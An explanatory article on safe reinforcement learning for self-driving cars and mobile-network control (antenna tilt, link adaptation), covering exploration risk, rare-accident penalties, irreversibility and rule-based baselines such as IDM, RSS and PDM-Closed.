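# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and cellular network control

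## Reinforcement learning, driving and mobile networks: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where an error has consequences outside the computer. For example, a bad manoeuvre by a driverless car can kill someone, and a badly set antenna in a mobile phone network can leave a neighbourhood without a signal.

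Engineers in both fields want the improvement without the errors, so they have to decide whether the training itself must respect safety limits or whether it is enough to train in simulation and then check the finished controller's actions. The answer may well differ between a car and a network, because errors in the two differ in how much harm they do and how easily they can be undone.

### The learning loop

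The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), identifies two distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. Nobody tells the learner which action is correct, so it has to find out by trying, and the effect of an action may appear only several steps later.

At each time step, the controller observes a state, meaning the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes a new state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

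One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery has two readings, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

The book doesn't give the other numbers, so this example assumes that each search collects two cans and each wait collects one. It also assumes that searching on a high battery drains it to low three times in ten, and that searching on a low battery runs it flat four times in ten. With a low battery, waiting earns an immediate reward of 1 and recharging earns nothing. Recharging is still the better choice because it restores the battery to high, so the robot can search without the risk of running flat. To take these later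 rewards into account, the learner needs a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from a given state onwards.

In symbols, the robot faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
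- $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for that action.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any information from the past that still affects what happens next. A description of traffic that left out the speed of the car ahead would not be Markov.

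A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Many methods get there through the Q-function, which gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

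If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot acts optimally after its first action, the Q-values on a low battery are about 14.2 for recharging, 13.8 for waiting and 13.3 for searching.

Those figures come from known probabilities, which a real learner lacks. Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms, starts from guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

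Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the robot's estimate for searching on a low battery is 13, its estimate for the best action on a high battery is 15, and $\eta$ is 0.1. It searches, the battery dies, and the rescuer recharges it to high. The estimate for searching on a low battery drops from 13 to 12.75. Because one breakdown changes the estimate so little, the robot may need many breakdowns before it stops searching on a low battery. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates Q instead.

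A controller that always repeats its best-known action never discovers a better one, so controllers also have to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. The usual method is to act at random with some probability ε and take the best-known action otherwise. That probability need not be small. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (Demirel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained at the equipment maker Ericsson by running 40 copies side by side. The copy with the highest ε acted at random 40% of the time, and the one with the lowest did so about once in 6,000 steps. This much exploration was acceptable because every copy ran in a simulator.

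Exploration is only part of the safety problem. The robot avoids breakdowns because the penalty for a rescue is three cans. If the penalty were half a can, the best policy under the same assumptions would be to search on a low battery and accept the breakdowns, and more training would not change that. The designer decides how much benefit offsets a given harm when setting the reward, which is why many researchers add a separate constraint on harm to the decision problem.

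### Where the experience comes from

A learner can get its experience from the live system, from records or from a simulator.

In online learning, the controller acts on a real road or network and updates its policy from the results. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, judge this too risky for setting antennas because it means trying untried adjustments on a network that customers are using.

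They turned to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded decisions without acting on the live system. Their data were 309,435 records from real 4G networks, in which an existing rule-based controller had adjusted the antennas. Operators collect such records anyway, at little or no cost. But each record shows only what followed the action taken. The controller mostly left the antennas alone, so the data contain far less about what happens when they are adjusted.

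In a simulator, an agent can try any action, and it can do so on a large scale. For their main results, Demirel and colleagues used 240,000 simulated scenarios of five seconds each, which gave about 3 billion training samples from roughly two weeks of simulated radio time. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, says it has driven billions of miles in simulation. It has driven about 200 million real miles without a human at the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

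In a closed-loop simulation, the controller's actions change what happens next, but the surrounding traffic does not always respond to them. *nuPlan*, a widely used driving benchmark, has a "non-reactive" mode that, as *Shift & Drift* (2026) explains, replays the other vehicles from a recording, so a driver whom the planner cuts off continues as recorded. In the "reactive" mode, a simple car-following formula controls the other vehicles, so they can slow down. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with learned traffic models to make the reactions more realistic.

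Some evidence suggests that reactions matter in training as well as in testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that training in reactive closed-loop simulation cut collision rates by up to 27.0% on one driving dataset and by up to 79.5% in dense traffic on another, compared with models trained without that feedback. Both figures are best cases, and the gap between them suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how crowded the road is.

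Developers can also mix real and simulated data. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) trains an antenna controller on data from both the physical network and a digital twin, a simulator that mimics it. Real data arrive slowly because the antenna moves only once every several time slots, and each sample takes that long to collect.

Imitation learning uses records differently, by training a policy to copy what an expert did in each recorded situation. It needs no reward. This is a form of supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. Sutton and Barto point out that examples that are both correct and representative of every situation are hard to get. A policy that copies human drivers may drift slightly off their path and reach a position that no driver in the records was ever in, where it has no example to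 copy. Imitation is still common in driving. Of the five leading planners that *Shift & Drift* compares, three learned by imitation, one learned by reinforcement learning, and one follows hand-written rules.

### Driving: a new plan several times a second

A motion planner is the part of the driving software that works out where the car should go over the next few seconds. Other software must first turn raw sensor data into a description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar signals over time to identify objects and their meaning.

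In CommonRoad, a standard format for planning problems, each problem consists of a road network, fixed and moving obstacles, a model of the vehicle, a goal, constraints and cost functions (*CommonRoad-Game*, 2026). The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. A separate tracking controller turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

In the *nuPlan-R* set-up, the planner $\pi$ takes the map $m$ and the history of observations $x$, and the controller $C$ carries out the plan, so the car's next state is $s_{t+1} = C(\pi(m, x))$. The car and the traffic around it update ten times a second. The interval varies between systems. The planner in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) produces a new plan every 0.53 seconds in simulation, while a tracker follows the current plan at 30 steps a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres between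 plans.

In reinforcement learning terms, the scene is the state and the trajectory is the action. The reward is harder to define. The *nuPlan* score combines measures such as staying on the drivable surface, not driving against the traffic, avoiding harsh movements, and progress along the route compared with a human expert. These measures can conflict. A car that never moves commits no traffic offence but makes no progress, so the designer has to give progress some weight against caution.

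### Antenna tilt: one degree, hours or days apart

A radio access network is the set of base stations and software that connects phones to a mobile network by radio. Each base station typically serves three cells, one per antenna. The operator judges the cells by key performance indicators (KPIs) such as coverage or dropped calls. Remote electrical tilt lets the operator change the vertical angle of an antenna's beam through software.

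*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off between coverage and capacity. Coverage measures how well the signal reaches the area the cell is meant to serve, and capacity measures how many phones the cell can handle at once at a reference data rate. Pointing the beam further down raises capacity but shrinks the covered area, possibly leaving holes where phones find no usable signal.

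Changing an antenna's tilt by one degree can move the centre of its beam by hundreds of metres on the ground. In the simulation, the antennas stand 32 metres high and tilt between 1° and 16° below the horizontal. On flat ground, the centre of the beam lands about 370 metres away at 5° and about 300 metres away at 6°. The change is much larger near the horizon, where going from 1° to 2° brings that point in from about 1,800 metres to about 900.

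A beam that reaches too far interferes with neighbouring cells, making their own signals harder to receive. A cell's performance therefore depends on its neighbours' tilts as well as its own. In the simulated network of 21 cells, the state for each cell is its current tilt and three scores for coverage, capacity and quality, with the quality score used as a proxy for interference. The action is to tilt up, tilt down or do nothing. The same policy is applied to each cell separately, and the quality score is its only information about the neighbours' effect on that cell. When several cells change tilt at once, some of what happens in a cell after its action is caused by its neighbours' actions.

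The controller acts at fixed intervals, for example every hour or every weekday, using KPIs gathered since its last decision. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere treat each decision as a separate problem, called a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees the state, acts and receives a score, without considering how the current tilt affects later choices. The later paper with Iakovidis calls this a severe approximation and uses a full MDP. The bandit form is easier to learn from records but cannot represent a sequence of small tilts that improves performance only at the end.

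*Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) lists reinforcement learning as one of three families of methods for tuning antennas, alongside approaches that use a statistical model of the network to search directly for good settings.

### Link adaptation: a choice within milliseconds

Link adaptation sets the data rate on a radio link, whose quality changes as phones move and other transmissions start and stop. Before each transmission, the base station picks a modulation and coding scheme from a standard list. The scheme determines how many bits the signal carries and what share of them is used for error correction. The aim is to pick the fastest scheme the phone can still decode, since a slower one wastes airtime.

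The phone replies to each packet with an acknowledgement or a failure notice. After a failure the base station sends the packet again, up to four more times in the 5G system that Demirel and colleagues simulated. They treat the life of one packet as a complete MDP episode of one to five steps. The state includes recent reports of channel quality, earlier successes and failures, and the data still waiting to go out. The reward at attempt $n$ is

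$$r_n = \begin{cases} SE_n & \text{if the packet arrives} \\ -\alpha n & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where $SE_n$ is spectral efficiency, the amount of data delivered per unit of airtime and bandwidth, counted over all attempts so far. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for failure, which grows with each attempt. Without it, a policy might gamble on high rates and lean on retransmission.

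All this happens in less than a millisecond, so even a recent channel report may be out of date. The controller therefore receives a history of reports and discards those that are too old.

### The two sectors compared

An antenna tilt controller may act once an hour, so an engineer can review each change before it takes effect. A driving planner running at ten steps a second acts 36,000 times an hour, and link adaptation for one busy phone can involve up to 3.6 million one-millisecond transmission intervals in that time. People cannot review steering plans or data rates that quickly, so any check on them has to be automatic.

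The cases divide differently by how easily a mistake can be undone. A collision cannot be undone, and a Waymo executive told Axios that AI in the physical world has no refresh button. A network can resend a lost packet within milliseconds. A bad antenna tilt falls in between, because the operator can reset the antenna, but customers may already have gone without service for hours.

| | Driving | Cellular network |
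|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Death or serious injury | Loss of service across one or more cells, including emergency calls |
| Reversibility | None after a collision | Tilt: the operator can restore the old angle, but not the calls already lost. Link adaptation: the base station resends the packet |
| Decision interval | About 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Tilt: hours or days. Link adaptation: about a millisecond |
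| Controlled units | One vehicle per planner, with the same software across a fleet | Up to thousands of cells, which affect one another |
| Who is answerable | Driver, manufacturer or fleet operator, depending on the law and on who or what was driving | Mainly the network operator, to its customers and regulator |

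## What trial and error can cost on a road and in a network

A controller has to explore to improve, and some of the actions it tries on a road or in a mobile network will cause harm. If it learns only from its own experience, it can't reliably avoid a harmful action until that action has caused harm, usually more than once.

Confirming that an action is safe also takes many tries. To be 95% confident that an action causes harm less than once in 1,000 tries, an engineer needs about 3,000 tries without any harm. If the action causes harm more often than that, road users or phone customers are harmed before the engineer finds out.

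A controller can also learn from records, a simulator or an expert. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a driver who wants to become skilled on snow and starts by driving slowly to a wide open space. The driver knows roughly what a skid will do before having one, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider such advance knowledge critical for machines too. The better the sources of that knowledge are, the less harm a controller has to cause to learn.

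### When an accident happens once in a million attempts

A designer can penalize accidents heavily and leave the learner to avoid them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* why this works badly when accidents are rare.

Their example is overtaking. An attempt without an accident has a total reward, or return, between −1 and 1, with smooth, completed overtakes at the top of the range. An attempt that ends in an accident has a return of −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by about pr.

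Suppose p is one in a million and the designer sets the penalty r at 1,000. Accidents lower the expected return by only 0.001. If a completed overtake scores 1 and an abandoned one scores −1, a policy can make up that loss by completing one more overtake in every 2,000. Training will therefore favor it over a safer policy that makes slightly less progress. For the penalty to matter, r has to be around 1/p, which here is a million. The expected return then falls by 1, and the policy would have to complete one more overtake in every two to make up the loss. To guarantee that accidents stay below p, the paper requires r to be much larger still.

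The trouble is that a penalty of this size makes the returns extremely noisy. Writing R for the return of one attempt, the paper proves that

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge (p-p^2)r^2 - 2p(1-p)r - (1-p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

With r = 1/p, the variance is about 1/p. If one attempt in a million ends in an accident, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, while the returns of accident-free attempts differ by at most 2. The learner would need about 100 million attempts to estimate a policy's expected return to within a standard error of 0.1, compared with at most 100 if there were no accidents. The target for p is nearer one in a billion, which would make the variance and the number of attempts needed about a thousand times larger.

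The learner goes long stretches without an accident. A run of 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no accidents. During such a run, a reckless policy looks better than a careful one because it completes more overtakes.

When an accident does come, it swamps everything else. In a batch of 1,000 attempts that would otherwise average 0.8, one accident brings the average down to about −999. The authors train with a policy gradient, a method that changes the network's weights θ in the direction

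$$\hat{\nabla} = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The return R multiplies the adjustment for every action in the attempt. In the paper's merging example, an attempt contains about 250 decisions, so a single crash would make all 250 less likely, including the harmless ones, through adjustments about a million times the usual size. Subtracting a reference value from R is a standard way to reduce noise, but according to the paper, estimating that value is subject to the same variance.

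They also conclude that any algorithm that optimises expected return needs at least 1/p attempts, because that is the average number it takes to see one accident. This assumes that accidents are the only sign of danger, but near misses are also warnings and are more common. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same variance problem and suggests estimating the gradient only from crashes and near misses, assuming that ordinary driving contributes nothing to it on average. That could help a great deal in a simulator, where developers can stage as many near misses as they like.

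Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the learning. Their learned policy makes decisions such as which cars to overtake, and a planner that does not learn turns those decisions into a trajectory under hard constraints. The variance result shows that putting a rare penalty inside an expected reward is a poor way to make a learner drive safely, though it does not prove that a learner can never do so.

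### The car that learned in 11 attempts

In 2018, the self-driving company Wayve let a real car learn by trial and error. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. The car, a modified two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, had to follow the lane along 250 metres of private road.

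The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and its steering angle. It chose a steering angle and a target speed, and the software added random noise to both so that the car would explore. The team had to tune this noise carefully, because more noise exposed the car to more situations but also made its movements harder for the safety driver to predict.

The reward was forward speed. An attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so a policy's total reward amounted to the distance it covered before an intervention. The driver then took about ten seconds to return the car to the centre of the lane, while the on-board computer updated the policy.

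The team compared two versions of the learner, one using raw camera images and one using a compressed description of each image, with two controllers that learned nothing. These are the best results for each:

| Controller | Training attempts | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 |
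| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The number of attempts is very small, but it excludes the simulated driving that the team used beforehand to choose the algorithm's settings. The task was also simple. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team discarded the attempt, so the policy learned nothing about traffic.

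It helped that failures were common and had minor consequences. The learner that used raw images covered about 8.5 metres per training attempt, so it got frequent feedback about its mistakes. At 10 km/h, a car moves less than three metres in a second, which gives a safety driver time to react. Kendall and colleagues recognised that training would get harder as the driving improved, because interventions would become less frequent and the signal weaker. Learning from rare accidents is difficult for the same reason.

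*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that a year later, Wayve demonstrated driving in complex urban scenes with a policy trained to imitate expert human drivers. A car trained by imitation does not need to fail to learn.

### Early losses in a simulated network

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) studied the early phase of training, when a learner explores most. The team, mostly based at Ericsson, simulated an urban network with 21 cells and 2,000 phones and compared learners with a rule-based controller of the kind that already sets antenna tilts in real networks.

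Each cell had three risk scores between 0 and 1, for coverage, capacity and quality, with higher scores being worse. The reward combined them:

$$r = -\log\left(1 + \mathrm{COV}^2 + \mathrm{CAP}^2 + \mathrm{QUAL}^2\right)$$

It ranges from 0, when there is no risk, to about −1.39, when all three scores are at their maximum.

A deep Q-network free to choose any available tilt change started with a significantly worse reward than the rule-based controller. It also started with a much higher coverage risk, which is the risk that some phones would have no usable signal. Quality was also worse, though by less, and tilt did not affect capacity in these experiments. The learner improved during training, and a different type of learner followed a similar pattern. A shield that compared each proposed action with the rule-based controller's removed most of the early shortfall.

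Vannella and colleagues measured average rewards in a simulated network of the same size. Random actions scored −0.562, a deep Q-network stopped after 500 training steps, before it had finished learning, scored −0.327, and the rule-based controller scored −0.219. The unfinished learner had closed about two-thirds of the gap between random behaviour and the existing rules. However, its worst-performing cell averaged −0.527, which was better than the −0.626 under the rules.

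Both simulations reset the antennas to random angles between episodes. A live network starts from angles that engineers have chosen, so a random change there is probably more likely to make things worse.

### How one cell's change harms its neighbours

Suppose cell A raises its beam from 5° to 4° below the horizontal. In these simulations, that moves the centre of the beam about 90 metres further out on flat ground. If cell B serves the phones there, A's signal interferes more with B's. If A tilts its beam down instead, phones at the edge of its area may lose their signal or connect to B, which then has more phones to serve.

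An experiment in A can therefore harm service for B's customers. If B left its own antenna alone at that step, the learner may also wrongly attribute the drop in quality to doing nothing and lower its estimate of that action's value.

Exploring in many cells at once makes this worse. If each of the 21 cells takes a random action one time in ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one does so at any given step. With three possible actions per cell, the network has about 10 billion possible combinations of actions, too many to try. *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks*, a post by Ericsson researchers, gives the dependence between neighbouring sites as one reason antenna settings are hard to optimise.

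An operator could limit the confusion by changing one cell at a time and leaving its neighbours fixed. Learning would be slower, since each change needs its own measurement period of hours or days.

### Harm that can be undone and harm that cannot

Moldovan and Abbeel judge the safety of exploration by whether the controller can get back to where it started. They call a decision problem ergodic if some policy can reach any state from any other, or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but most physical systems lack it because they would break before the learner had explored much.

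They therefore propose a weaker requirement. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone stops the experiment, a return policy can bring the system back to its starting state with probability at least δ. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends. Checking whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can compute. This keeps the guarantee but may rule out some safe exploration.

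An operator can almost always undo a change in antenna tilt by restoring the old angle. But if the change causes an emergency call to fail, the resulting harm may be permanent. The operator therefore also needs a limit on how much service it is willing to lose while the system learns.

Repetition matters more when harm is irreversible. If each exploratory action has a probability q of causing irreversible harm, the chance of taking n such actions without that harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. If a driving planner takes ten such actions a second and q is one in a million, the chance of at least one irreversible harm is about 3.5% in an hour and about 97% in 100 hours. A network operator can make up for an hour of poor coverage with better service later, but nothing can offset a fatal crash.

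*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which the paper regards as incapacity.

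They also point out a flaw in the usual definition of eventual optimality, which judges an agent only from its current position. An agent in a trap, such as a wrecked car that receives no reward, therefore counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem has limited relevance to driving because carmakers don't need a controller that would be optimal in every conceivable world, and engineers already know a lot about how cars behave. It is a good reason to avoid open-ended exploration but does not rule out a bounded experiment like Wayve's.

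Engineers can sometimes make a harm reversible. Wayve's car drove slowly with a safety driver on board, so leaving the lane led only to a ten-second reset. *ReBound* (2026) uses a separate reset policy to get a one-tenth-scale car driving again within a few seconds of most collisions. The car can therefore keep learning in the physical world, and it learned to drive faster than existing methods allowed. In link adaptation, errors are already easy to undo, so a small amount of live exploration is much easier to accept.

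### What remains if nobody explores on public roads

Published research supports the objection that developers do not let untrained policies drive in traffic. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), reinforcement learning for driving needs millions of interactions and relies heavily on simulation. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, ran 512 simulated environments in parallel and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Telecom companies are cautious too, and Ericsson says that random exploration is usually not allowed on live networks.

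The objection is right about the early phase of learning, when the system makes many mistakes, and that phase should take place in a simulator. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and running hundreds of simulations at once greatly shortens the wait for a one-in-a-million accident.

The finished policy still has to work outside the simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that simulations tend to leave out errors in how a vehicle carries out commands, and so overestimate its safety margins. It also notes that finite training covers only a fraction of the rare cases. A penalty for hitting a fallen tree has no effect on the policy if no fallen trees appear in the simulator.

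When a car meets a situation unlike anything in its training, even the action it rates most highly has an unknown effect. By taking that action the car is in effect exploring, even if its designers have removed all randomness from how it chooses actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, expect any sufficiently general agent to meet such situations eventually, however carefully it was trained in controlled settings.

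Network conditions can also change after a policy has been trained. Ericsson says that the radio environment may change every few seconds and that a model may soon become obsolete unless it keeps learning. Letting the model learn on the live network brings back some of the exploration risk that simulation was meant to remove.

Plaut and colleagues propose that an agent should ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that knows nothing in advance cannot tell them apart without trying one. They prove that if the agent has a mentor and knowledge carries over between similar situations, its average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even when some errors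 are irreversible.

The guarantee improves slowly, though. Over T decisions, the bound on the agent's total shortfall against the mentor grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The tilt controller's state has four numbers, which gives an exponent of 0.9. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per decision would then take about 1,000 times as many decisions. A traffic scene has many more dimensions, so the bound would shrink more slowly still.

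The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. An engineer could answer in time for antenna tilt, but a driving planner would have to get most of its help from another automatic controller that engineers already trust.

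## The rule-based and expert-guided controllers already in use

The controllers that engineers already trust consist mostly of hand-written rules and manually chosen settings, and a learned controller has to improve on them to be worth the risk. Such controllers run live mobile networks. In driving, they range from a car-following formula published in 2000 to planners that still score near the top of research benchmarks.

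### Following the car ahead

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for how hard to accelerate or brake behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, and it has since become a standard way to control a simulated car. It sets the acceleration at each moment:

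$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - a\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would like to reach, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the gap it would like to keep and $a$ its maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. The second term reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed, and the third makes it brake when the gap is too short. The desired gap usually takes the form

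$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $s_0$ is the gap at a standstill, $T$ a time gap, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing in and $b$ a comfortable braking rate.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a desired speed of 30 m/s, and $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 m and $T$ = 1.5 s. On an empty road, it accelerates at 0.8 m/s². Behind a vehicle that is also travelling at 20 m/s, its desired gap is 32 metres. If the actual gap is only 20 metres, it brakes at about 1.8 m/s² and eventually settles about 36 metres behind. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the desired gap is 173 metres, and the car starts to slow down nearly 200 metres away.

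IDM controls only speed. Other software has to choose the lane, and without it the car would wait behind a broken-down lorry indefinitely.

### A safe distance and the assumptions behind it

IDM produces a plausible gap, but its formula does not show that the gap is long enough for an emergency. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes rules that do. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it cannot prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

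For a car following another in the same lane, RSS considers a worst case. The lead car brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react, accelerates throughout that time, and then brakes at no less than a guaranteed minimum rate. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

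The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

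Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer considerably:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

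The car in the IDM example would settle about four metres closer to the car ahead than RSS allows under the original assumptions, but a slightly longer time gap would bring it up to the required distance.

More cautious assumptions also reduce a lane's capacity. With cars five metres long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the original distance, but only about 1,020 if every driver allows for a lead car that stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, because these values determine what one driver may expect of another. If the lead car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, a rear car that follows the rule exactly can still hit it at about 23 km/h.

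When a gap becomes unsafe, RSS allows the rear car its response time, then requires it to brake at its minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. Because a gap has to become unsafe before a collision can happen, the paper can prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for following distances in KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, and extends the guarantee to executable code. RSS does not depend on how a planner works, so developers can also use it to check a learned planner's output at run time.

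### PDM-Closed and the nuPlan challenge

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a complete planner around IDM. PDM-Closed, short for Predictive Driver Model (Closed), works in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centrelines.
2. It forecasts the other road users for eight seconds by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
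3. It runs IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on three paths: the centreline and one metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
4. It simulates how the car would carry out each proposal.
5. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

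The team tested PDM-Closed on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios from the *nuPlan* benchmark, each 15 seconds long. A planner scores up to 100 per scenario, and an at-fault collision usually brings the score to zero. PDM-Closed averaged 92 when the other cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed a recording. In the same two conditions, plain IDM scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. Without its crude forecast, PDM-Closed dropped from 92 to 86.

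An early version of PDM-Hybrid, a variant of PDM-Closed, won the 2023 *nuPlan* challenge ahead of 24 other teams. The challenge also rewarded predicting where a human driver would go over the next eight seconds, which PDM-Closed did poorly. PDM-Hybrid therefore uses a neural network to adjust only the part of the plan beyond the first two seconds. The simulated car follows only those first two seconds, so the network improved the prediction score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving. When the team let the network adjust the whole plan, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

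*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the organisers' account, also describes the best closed-loop entry as mostly rule-based. It concludes that learned planners needed further processing of their plans before they could drive in closed loop.

PDM-Closed had some advantages that a real car lacks. The simulator gave it a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. It never changes lanes, because attempts often ended in collisions. A recording of the human driver scored only 80 with reactive traffic, probably because a recording cannot respond when the other cars do something new. PDM-Closed's score of 92 is therefore not evidence that it drives better than a person.

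### Planners that copy human drivers

Most of the learned planners that PDM-Closed beat were trained to imitate human drivers. Dauner and colleagues showed the weakness of this approach with PDM-Open, a small neural network trained to predict a human driver's path from the lane centreline and the car's recent movement. It scored 86 for predicting human paths, the highest of any planner they tested, but only 54 for driving in reactive traffic. In one scenario, it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road.

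Giving the network more information about the car's past could make it drive worse. In a version without the centreline, adding two seconds of past movement raised the prediction score from 69 to 72 but cut the driving score from 51 to 38. This is probably because a driver's next move usually resembles the last one, so a network that repeats the last move predicts human driving well, but when it drives, it also repeats its own mistakes.

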